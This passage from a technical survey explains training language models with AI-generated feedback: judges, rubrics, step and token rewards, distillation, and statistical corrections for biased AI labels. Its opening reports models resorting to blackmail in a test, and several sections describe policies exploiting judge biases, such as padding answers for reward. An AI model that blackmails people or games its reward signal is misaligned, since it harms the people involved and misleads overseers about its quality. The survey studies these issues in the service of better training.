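Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. These look like ordinary pre-training text, but a language model wrote them. Training on both reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) places such documents between pre-training and the fine-tuning that shapes behaviour. It reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if the earlier documents described different rules. In this approach, people contribute mainly by writing the constitution, and that one document guides a very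 large amount of generated text.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict can do more computation on a hard problem than one that must answer in the next token. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the judge explains which summary is better, and the researchers add its explanation to the prompt and then read off the probabilities of "1" and "2". With short instructions, this raised agreement with human annotators on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Averaging over 16 separately sampled explanations lowered agreement, while Bai and colleagues found a small benefit from averaging over five. The effect of this kind of prompting was modest in both studies, which used models that had not been trained to reason at length.

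In *RLLM* (short for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model), Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta trained a judge specifically to reason about another model's answers. The method, which they also include in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), uses reinforcement learning twice.

To train the judge, the researchers collected mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a simple program to check, such as those with complicated expressions. They took 16 answers to each problem from Qwen3-1.7B, the model they planned to improve. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked every answer as correct or incorrect, and the researchers built a balanced set of 18,774 examples from the results. In training, the judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote an analysis followed by a verdict, and received a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the larger model's and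 0 otherwise. Its accuracy on held-out examples rose from about 70% to 81%.

To train the policy, the researchers had it write eight answers to each problem. The judge analysed each answer and gave it a score, and the researchers used only the score as the reward. The analysis helped the judge decide on a score but was never shown to the policy.

With the 32-billion-parameter judge, the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%. The best result with a conventional reward model was 36.1%, but those models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. In a fairer comparison, Qwen3-1.7B acted as its own judge, with reasoning but no extra training, and reached 38.8%, higher than with any of the larger conventional reward models. Reasoning therefore seems to help in mathematics even without a larger judge, although an 8-billion-parameter model from an older generation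 did no better as a reasoning judge than the conventional reward models.

Reasoning does not help with every kind of label. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes PatternRM, a 27-billion-parameter model that detects four kinds of unwanted response pattern. The researchers trained one version to reason first and another to answer directly. The direct version scored 71.3% and the reasoning version 70.2% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They used the direct version for reinforcement learning because it scored slightly higher and needed less compute. Recognising a familiar pattern may need less reasoning than checking a derivation.

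### Rubrics

Many useful tasks have no single correct answer but have requirements that a judge can check one at a time. A rubric lists these requirements. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Some items in the rubric are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Others are general principles, such as clear organisation and engaging language.

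A language model usually writes the rubric as well. Lambert reproduces one set of instructions for science questions, in which the model receives a question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. Essential, important and optional criteria have weights from 1 to 5, while common mistakes, called pitfalls, have weights of −1 or −2. A judge then decides which criteria apply to each answer from the policy.

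The following shortened rubric uses those categories for a question about the conservation of energy. The weights and marks are illustrative.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Applies to the answer? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that total mechanical energy is the same before and after | Essential | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Calculates kinetic and potential energy at each stage | Important | 4 | No | 0 |
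| Gives a concrete example, such as a pendulum | Optional | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Fails to mention that the calculation ignores friction | Pitfall | −2 | Yes | −2 |

One simple way to turn the marks into a reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the criterion applies and 0 if it does not. The denominator is the highest possible number of points. Here the reward is $(5+1-2)/10=0.4$. If the policy adds the missing calculation, the reward doubles to 0.8.

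The weights strongly affect what a policy learns. This answer could gain as much from mentioning friction as from adding two optional examples with a weight of 1 each, and a policy will learn to do whichever is easier. A developer who considers one requirement indispensable can give zero reward to any answer that fails it, even if it meets all the others.

People may write the reference answers, a general rubric for each subject and the instructions for generating detailed rubrics. If a reference answer contains an error, the model that writes the rubric may turn the error into a criterion, and the policy will then earn rewards for repeating it. Rubrics help because each judgement is narrower than an overall score. A judge may be unsure how good an essay is but still be able to tell whether it discusses a particular cause.

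### Marks on individual steps

All of these rewards apply to a whole answer. Developers can also give credit to individual reasoning steps by estimating how likely the policy is to succeed after each one, using the repeated continuations described earlier. Alternatively, they can ask a judge to read the numbered steps and mark each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant. Using a judge takes far less computation, but it relies on the judge to find any mistakes. Developers can use marks from either source to train a process reward model, which predicts the mark of a step in a new solution.

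The developer then has to decide how much reward each step should earn. Giving one point for every correct step has an obvious flaw, since the policy can earn more by adding trivial steps. A better reward is the change in the estimated chance of success:

$$r_t=\hat v_t-\hat v_{t-1}$$

where $\hat v_t$ is the estimate after step $t$. In the earlier example, where the estimate fell from 0.75 to about 0.13, the fourth step earns about −0.63. Over a whole solution these rewards add up to the final estimate minus the initial one. An extra step that leaves the chance of success unchanged earns nothing.

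A reasoning judge can take a solution's steps into account without scoring each one. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that their judge reads the full solution and can detect a mistake in the middle that a program comparing final answers would miss. But the judge still returns a single score, so the policy's reward doesn't indicate where the mistake was.

The company Cursor used the locations of mistakes to train its Composer 2.5 coding model. As Lambert describes it, a judge checked the model's work against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. Cursor then trained the model to match, without the hint, the predictions it made with the hint. People had to choose the bugs on the list, but they did not have to find them in each piece of work.

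### Grading every token

Cursor's method is a form of on-policy distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the older, offline version, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them, so the student practises only on the teacher's text. When the student writes its own answer, an unusual word or a small mistake can leave it with a partial answer that the teacher would never have written. It has had no practice in recovering from this, so it may make further mistakes.

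In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer, and the teacher grades each token. The student, which is the policy, trains to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens that the student has written before position $t$. The objective compares the two models' predictions at every point in the student's own text. Lambert also gives a simpler version that fits into an ordinary reinforcement-learning program, with a separate signal for each token:

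$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the signal is $\log 3\approx1.1$, and training makes that token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is about −1.6. A single pass over the student's answer provides all the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher doesn't need to generate any text.

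An analysis of imitation learning from robotics and similar fields explains why this might matter for long answers. If an imitator makes errors at a certain rate on the teacher's examples, the expected number of errors in its own work can grow with the square of the length. If the teacher corrects the imitator's own attempts, the growth can be linear, so doubling the length of an answer could double the errors instead of quadrupling them. Lambert warns that the mathematics does not transfer exactly to language models, which predict probabilities rather than single actions.

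The method usually requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, avoid this by matching tokens that cover the same characters. They also use a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability that the other model gives to the student's text. For a whole answer, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_T(y\mid x)\big]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)-H(\pi)$$

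where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the student's answers, a measure of how varied they are. Maximising this reward brings the student closer to the teacher but also makes its answers less varied. Gorbett and Shirazi did not see the answers become repetitive, though they did not test long training runs.

In the same study, a small model trained with the strongest teacher beat its original version in 70% of comparisons, as judged by other language models. In a control where the teacher's parameters were random, the trained model still won 55.8%. Some of the improvement evidently did not come from the teacher's knowledge, so studies without such a control may attribute too much of the improvement to the labels.

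A teacher's grades measure how closely the student matches the teacher, not whether the student is right. If the teacher makes the same mistake as the student, it will give every token of that mistake a high grade. Distilling a large model into a smaller one still depends on the pre-training run that produced the large one.

### Cost and information per label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* puts the cost of one AI comparison at about $0.06 at 2023 prices, less than a tenth of its estimate for a human comparison. Each AI comparison needed two passes, each with 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of explanation. At those prices, a judge that wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning in each pass would have cost about $0.29 per comparison. Prices have fallen a lot since then, but long reasoning still multiplies the cost of a label.

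The table compares the methods by the number of tokens a model has to read or write. It assumes answers of 1,000 tokens, solutions of ten steps, a critique of 200 tokens and 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The counts exclude the prompt and instructions.

| Method | Tokens per label or graded answer | What the label contains |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison in both orders | 4,000 | One probability for two answers |
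| One critique and revision | 2,200 | A complete new answer |
| Direct score | 1,000 | One number |
| Score after reasoning | 3,000 | One number |
| Rubric with ten criteria, checked separately | 10,000 | Ten marks, combined into one number |
| Step estimates from 16 continuations | About 72,000 | Ten numbers, one per step |
| On-policy distillation | 1,000 | 1,000 numbers, one per token |

On-policy distillation gives by far the most detailed signal for the compute it uses, but it requires a suitable teacher. Estimating the value of steps from continuations takes the most compute, and it suits developers who can check final answers but have no model good enough to judge the steps. A rubric produces ten marks, but training uses only their sum, so the policy can learn which criterion it failed only through comparisons across many answers.

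The total cost also depends on how often the developer needs a label. With pairwise comparisons, the developer pays for the labels once, and a small reward model trained on them then scores the policy's answers cheaply. A judge that scores answers directly has to run throughout training. In *RLLM*, the policy generated eight answers to each of 32 problems per step, so a run of 1,000 steps would need 256,000 judgements, compared with the 18,774 labelled examples used to train the judge.

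Comparing answers with one another takes still more computation. Eight answers form 28 pairs, which means 56 comparisons in both orders, or about 1.8 million over the same run. Whitehouse and colleagues reduced this to 14 comparisons per problem by picking one answer at random and comparing the other seven with it. In their tests on open-ended requests, more comparisons improved results on hard prompts but made little difference elsewhere once the judge was comparing pairs.

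### Methods in released models

On-policy distillation has spread quickly among developers of open models. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with newer forms of distillation. For MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, separate groups trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics or programming, which were then distilled into one final model. Nvidia's report on Nemotron-Cascade 2, cited in *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), has "Multi-Domain On-Policy Distillation" in its title.

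When the teachers are specialists of this kind, the token grades mainly combine skills that the specialists have already learned through reinforcement learning. Distillation does not replace the rewards needed to train the specialists, but it lets the developer avoid running every kind of reinforcement learning on a single model, where progress in one area can undo progress in another.

Other developers mix human and AI preferences. According to Lambert, Nvidia combined human preference data from the labelling company Scale AI with feedback from language models for Nemotron Nano 3, the first Nemotron-Cascade and its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models. Anthropic uses its constitution to produce both rankings and rewritten answers for training Claude, but has not published how much of the training relies on each.

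Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes a reasoning model that Microsoft deliberately trained without distillation from other companies' models and with no synthetic text in pre-training. Microsoft argues that models acquire abilities faster by imitation, but that these abilities are harder to steer and less robust in long training runs. It trained three specialist models, for science and mathematics, for programming with tools, and for helpfulness and safety. It also used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, to help keep reinforcement learning going for thousands of steps. The model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, so strong reasoning does not require distillation from another company's model.

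## Whether AI labels are as good as human labels

The first premise of the argument is that developers lose little quality when they replace human labels with AI labels. Developers can measure the loss in three ways. Agreement is how often the AI makes the same choice as a human rater. Accuracy is how often the AI is right on tasks that have a correct answer, such as mathematics problems. Training value, which developers care about most, is how good a model becomes when trained on the labels.

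A judge can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose two judges each agree with people on 75% of pairs, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other makes all of its mistakes by choosing the longer answer. The random mistakes slow a policy's learning, while the preference for length teaches the policy to write too much.

### Policies trained on human and AI labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* measured how often AI labels agreed with human labels and how well each worked for training on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. For each task, the researchers took pairs of answers that people had already compared, with 92,000 pairs for summaries and over 40,000 for each kind of reply. They had the largest PaLM 2 model label the same pairs, then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. They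 used each reward model to train a policy, starting from the smallest PaLM 2 model, and people rated the policies' outputs.

| Measure | Labels | Summaries | Helpful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on new human preferences | Human | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on new human preferences | AI | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Raters preferred the policy to its starting model | Human | 73% | 64% | – |
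| Raters preferred the policy to its starting model | AI | 71% | 63% | – |
| Raters found the reply harmless | Human | – | – | 76% |
| Raters found the reply harmless | AI | – | – | 88% |

When raters compared the two trained policies side by side, they chose the one trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, essentially a tie. For harmless replies, AI labels produced the better policy. The starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time.

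The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels, but this hardly affected the policies. The accuracy test favoured human labels because its preference data came from the same collection as the human training labels. Accuracy also did not reliably predict how good the final policy would be. A simple judge prompt led to a reward model with 77.9% accuracy and a detailed prompt with reasoning to one with 74.2%, but the detailed prompt produced the better policy.

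Both summarising policies learned to write summaries nearly a quarter longer than the starting model's, and raters tend to prefer longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowers the win rates from 73% and 71% to 61% and 59%. AI labels still roughly match human labels, but much of the apparent gain from both kinds of label came from the extra length.

The largest judge agreed with human raters on 78.0% of summary pairs, the middle-sized one on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%. Human annotators agree with one another on an estimated 73–77% of pairs in this dataset, so the largest judge looks as reliable as a person, although the comparison is biased in its favour because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the annotators had been highly confident. Even the smallest judge's labels were useful for training. Raters preferred the policy trained on them to the starting model 68% of the time.

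The experiment used short, everyday texts and a small policy. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement after the adjustment for length. Adding AI labels to human labels for summaries did not help. The researchers advised that trained human experts should remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

### Strong critics and weak teachers

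Even when AI feedback improves a policy, using the same judge another way may improve it more. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* by separating the teacher, which writes the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, from the critic, which labels the comparisons that follow. Popular public recipes used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic.

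The researchers trained several open base models on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They used 10% of the prompts for demonstrations and the rest for comparisons. For the comparisons they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

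with the same symbols as in the human-feedback pipeline. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the rejected answer $y_l$.

Feedback from GPT-4 could raise win rates by more than 10 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the teacher, the model that writes the demonstrations. The researchers then had GPT-4 write demonstrations for all the prompts and trained the base models only on those. This matched or beat the full feedback pipeline for every base model. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, its feedback added little or nothing, and the results were similar when Claude filled both roles. Most of the gain from AI feedback had come from a strong critic making up for a weak teacher.

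Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simulated choice among 100 actions. The teacher usually picks actions around the 80th percentile of quality, and the untrained student picks actions around the 40th. Feedback comparing the student's own choices improves it, but less than copying the teacher does, because the student rarely picks excellent actions that the feedback could reward. Feedback could overtake copying if the student sometimes picked better actions than the teacher does.

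GPT-4 also judged the final win rates in the GPT-4 experiments. This should have helped the policies trained on its preferences, but judges tend to favour text in their own style, which would have helped the policies trained to imitate GPT-4. The study shows that a developer with access to a much stronger model may gain more from training on its answers than on its preferences. It did not test human labels, so it does not show that they are better than AI labels.

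### Later judges and harder subjects

Reports of high agreement with human experts helped make AI judges popular. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with experts on about 85% of comparisons. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes how developers went on to use judges for reward modelling and filtering synthetic data. Results from later experiments are more mixed.

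Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, compared AI and human labels again, with GPT-4o as the AI labeller and DPO as the training method. On Reddit summaries, the policy trained on AI labels beat its starting model 59.2% of the time, nearly matching the 60.2% achieved with human labels. On conversations from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, human labels gave a win rate of 55.7%, while AI labels gave 49.2%, which is no improvement on the starting model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these results, so they are weaker evidence about human preferences than the ratings in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They do show that AI labels did not always match human ones, even with a much newer labeller.

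A judge's errors are easier to count where correct answers exist. The 32-billion-parameter judge that Meta trained to mark mathematics was wrong on about 19% of held-out examples, yet the model trained on its rewards still improved considerably. Errors are harder to count in expert subjects without a simple answer key. *EuroExec* (2026) finds that frontier models fall short of experts on decisions that European executives face. It also tested one frontier model as a judge and found the same kinds of bias as earlier studies.

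*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examined LLM judges' scores by subject. In law, Mistral Large overrated both of the models being compared by nearly the same amount, so its estimate of the difference between them was right only by luck. In engineering, it greatly exaggerated the difference. Gemma 4 31B got the engineering comparison right, but only because it underrated both models about equally. A judge can therefore rank two models correctly in one test without being reliable in that subject.

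### Random error and systematic bias

More labels can make up for random errors. Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and that a judge reverses a share $e$ of the labels at random. The share of labels for A becomes

$$p(1-e)+(1-p)e$$

If $p$ is 0.70 and $e$ is 0.20, the share falls to 0.62. A still wins, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels to detect that lead equally well. If people are evenly split, the share stays at 0.50.

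Systematic bias pushes the labels in one direction, and collecting more labels doesn't remove it. Suppose people are evenly split between a short style and a long one, but an AI judge prefers the long style 58% of the time. A million AI labels give an estimate of 0.58 with a standard error of about 0.0005, which is still 0.08 too high. A reward model trained on these labels learns to score the long style higher by $\log(0.58/0.42)\approx0.32$ when the difference should be zero, so the policy learns to write longer answers.

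By contrast, 400 human labels have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50\times0.50}{400}}=0.025$$

They will usually give an estimate between 0.45 and 0.55. This is far less precise than the judge's estimate but closer to the truth.

Researchers have documented several biases of this kind in AI judges, which favour answers in a certain position, longer answers, answers with lists, and their own outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also lists sensitivity to the wording of the judge's instructions and errors caused by gaps in its knowledge. A developer can cancel much of the position bias by swapping the order of the answers, but no such simple procedure removes a false belief that the judge shares with the model being trained.

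Better judges have weaker biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer follows the instructions better. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, but only 12–15% of those of the MiniMax models. Adding harmless padding exposed a length bias of about 55% in Qwen3-1.7B and 13% in the MiniMax models. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts was −0.96. The sample is small, but the pattern agrees with the results for PaLM 2.

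Using several AI judges improves accuracy less when they make the same mistakes, as they often do. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If their votes have a correlation of 0.5, this falls to 77% under one study's model, which lets the chance of a correct vote vary from item to item. In the study's experiments, going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 48.2%, still below the 50% that guessing would give.

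### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Human labels are more useful if the judge also labels the same items, because the developer can then measure the judge's bias directly. A method called prediction-powered inference estimates the true share as

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

where $\tilde s$ is the judge's label, $s$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of items with only an AI label and $n$ is the number with both. The first average is the judge's estimate, and the second is the correction. The $n$ items have to be a random sample.

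In the example with the long and short styles, suppose the judge and the human raters disagree on 100 of the 400 pairs. In 66 the judge prefers the long answer and the person the short one, and in 34 it is the other way round. The net difference is 32 out of 400, or 0.08. Subtracting it from 0.58 gives the correct 0.50.

This correction removes the bias, but the standard error of the estimate is still 0.0247, hardly better than with the human labels alone. If the judge and the raters had disagreed on only 40 pairs, 36 in one direction and 4 in the other, the bias would have been the same but the standard error would have been 0.015. The million AI labels add much precision only if the judge usually agrees with people on individual pairs.

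When each answer is either right or wrong, developers can use the judge's error rates instead. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses this method. Let $q_1$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a model's true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

$$q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

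A judge with $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.8$ would score a model whose true accuracy is 50% at 55%, and one whose true accuracy is 80% at 76%. It overrates the weaker model and underrates the stronger one, which shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 21. A developer who knows both rates can solve the equation for the true accuracy, $\theta$.

The same rates matter for safety tests. A judge that detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers will flag 14% of all answers when 5% are failures, according to the formula in *Noisy but Valid* (2026). A developer who allows failures in up to 5% of answers should therefore compare the share this judge flags with 14%.

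Correcting a judge's bias can help more than switching to a better judge. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a Llama judge with a budget of 120 found half of the items that belonged at the top of a ranking. Choosing the comparisons more efficiently raised this only to 51%, because it refined a wrong ranking. Modelling the judge's bias instead raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%. Finding a given share of the top items cost less with a corrected cheap judge than with a frontier model.

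Corrections do not always carry over from one model to another. In the engineering test in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applying one shared set of error rates to both models exaggerated their difference even more. A version of prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model gave the most stable estimates. A policy changes throughout reinforcement learning, so a correction measured at the start may become wrong later.

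### Training on a mixture of labels

Developers can also correct the training loss itself. Simply adding a few human labels to many AI labels leaves the bias mostly in place, because the AI labels outnumber them. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead use the human labels to estimate how much the judge's errors change the DPO loss. When all the answers come from the same model, their corrected loss is

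$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i\in\text{AI}}\ell_i(\tilde z_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j\in\text{human}}\big[\ell_j(\tilde z_j)-\ell_j(z_j)\big]$$

where $\ell_i(z)$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$ with label $z$, $\tilde z$ is the AI label and $z$ is the human one. If the two sets of answers come from different models, the human-labelled pairs also need weights to make up for the difference.

Apart from constants and any error in those weights, the bound on the reward lost through imperfect labels is

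$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}$$

where $v$ measures how flexible the set of possible policies is, and $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people. More AI labels reduce only the left term. If a better judge lowers $\nu$ from 0.25 to 0.04, a developer needs about a sixth as many human labels for the same right term.

In most of their DPO experiments, the researchers reversed 40% of the human labels to imitate a poor judge, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. In another test, a small Qwen model supplied the poor labels and a larger one stood in for the human labellers. Language models judged the answers to produce the win rates in the table, and the answers were sampled at low randomness. For summaries, and for conversations with reversed labels, the judges compared the trained models' answers with reference answers.

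| Task | Starting model | Mixed labels | Mixed labels, corrected | All good labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, reversed labels | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Conversation, reversed labels | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Conversation, weak AI judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered about 90% of the loss with randomly reversed labels, but only about 60% with a real judge. Random reversals are an easy test because they do not favour long answers or any other style. The test with a real judge is closer to practice, although its "human" labels came from a model that also judged the results. The two Qwen models agreed on only 62% of pairs, so even a poor judge's labels were still quite useful for training.

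### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, examine how far AI labels can reduce the need for human labels in getting an unbiased estimate of a model's quality. They first show that a judge that agrees with the truth on a share $r$ of items can still misestimate a model's score by up to $1-r$ in either direction. A judge with 85% agreement might overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so without further assumptions it can reliably rank only models that differ by more than 30 points.

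A judge can even rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 84 right, and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 84 right and 4 more, for a true score of 88. Model B gets the same 84 right and 10 more, for a true score of 94. The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong because they differ from its own, and marks the rest right, so it gives A 96 and B 90.

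A correction can prevent this, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what it saves. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Using the judge is then worth at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

This holds no matter how many AI labels the developer collects. In the example with 400 pairs, the limit is about 1.3 when the judge disagrees with people on 100 pairs and 2.9 when it disagrees on 40.

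Their main result is that when a judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels. In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the saving exceeded this limit only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, GPT-4 came close to the limit for some models but never reached it. Letting a judge express its uncertainty as a probability helped a little.

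The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, a more general version of the theorem allows AI labels to reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to 20. The theorem applies to evaluation, not training, so it does not limit the share of training labels that can come from AI. A developer can train on a million AI labels and use a few thousand human ones to check the result. But as the trained model approaches the judge's level, AI labels become less useful for reducing the number of human labels in that check.

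### Targeting human effort

People can also improve the training labels directly by correcting the judge's likely mistakes. Xu and colleagues first have GPT-4o label every pair, then train a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they calculate the margin by which the reward model favours the answer GPT-4o chose. A large margin means the label fits the pattern of the others, while a small or negative one suggests a mistake.

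The researchers automatically reverse the labels with the most negative margins and ask people to label pairs from the next part of the list. They train the next reward model on the AI labels with large margins and the human labels, which they repeat several times to give them more weight. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, they use the final reward model to label all the pairs.

People labelled only 6% of the conversation pairs and 7% of the summary pairs. The table shows how often the resulting policies beat their starting model when GPT-4o was the AI labeller.

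| Labels | Conversation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with the same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Without the human labels, five rounds of the same procedure left the reward model's accuracy at about 75%, where it had started, but with them it reached 89.6% for conversations and 88.0% for summaries. The higher accuracies are suspicious, because reward models trained entirely on human labels reached only 72–79% in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The human labels in this study may have been more consistent than ordinary annotations, which would make the method look more effective than it would normally be.

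Targeted labels are also unsuitable for measuring a judge's bias. If people check only suspicious pairs and find that half of the AI labels are wrong, the error rate among the remaining pairs may be far lower. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates this kind of selective checking, among other problems, because it is common in practice. A developer who uses targeted labels for training still needs a separate random sample to estimate the bias.

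### Matching people who disagree

Human raters often disagree with one another, so "as good as human labels" can mean as good as one annotator or as good as a group. Suppose that in every pair 85% of people prefer the same answer. Two people chosen at random then agree

$$0.85^2+0.15^2\approx0.75$$

of the time. A judge that always chose the majority's answer would agree with a random person 85% of the time. A judge with 78% agreement does better than the human rate of 75%, but it still misses the majority's choice in 10% of pairs. A single annotator misses it in 15% of pairs, and a vote of three annotators in about 6%. This judge could replace one annotator without loss, but not three. Most comparisons for InstructGPT had only one annotator, so a judge would not have needed to be very good to match them.

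People disagree about which answer is better partly because some label carelessly and partly because they want different things. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and varied from person to person. Collecting more labels reduces the noise but not the differences in taste. If half of users want brief answers and half want detailed ones, a judge that always chooses the detailed answer will agree with people 50% of the time, as will one that always chooses the brief answer. A judge that gives each answer a probability of 0.50 describes the population better, but a policy still can't learn from its labels which user wants which style.

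Experts disagree too. *EuroExec* acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. Human labels can also be wrong, and the limit Dorner and colleagues prove applies equally to crowdworkers. When crowdworkers judge less accurately than the model performs its task, their labels are a poor substitute for expert ones.

Closer agreement with annotators may not be desirable. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted human preferences about harmlessness slightly less well than the one trained on human labels. But the policy trained with the AI-label reward model gave harmless replies 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels.

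## Judging work that the labeller could not produce

In most of the experiments described so far, the labeller was a more capable model than the policy. GPT-4 labelled comparisons for small open models, and a model with 120 billion parameters graded the answers of one with 1.7 billion. A developer that has the best model in the world has no better one to label its training data, so AI labels can help it extend what models can do only if a model can judge work it could not produce.

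A labeller can be stronger than the policy, about as strong, or weaker, and the gains have a different limit in each case.

| Labeller | What the policy can gain | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the policy | Abilities that the labeller already has | The labeller's own level |
| As strong, often a copy of the policy | Reliability at things the policy gets right only sometimes | How well a model detects its own mistakes |
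| Weaker than the policy | Possibly better work than the labeller could do | Mistakes that the labeller cannot see |

### Learning from a stronger model

Training on a stronger model's answers, grades or token probabilities is called distillation. If the student model learns to imitate the teacher's probabilities, the loss reaches its minimum when the two models behave identically, so more training cannot take the student past the teacher. Distillation helps a developer that is behind, but the leading developer has no stronger model to copy. How much Chinese AI companies depended on distillation became a political dispute in 2026.

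In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to grade answers against rubrics, so Claude served as a reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Others asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

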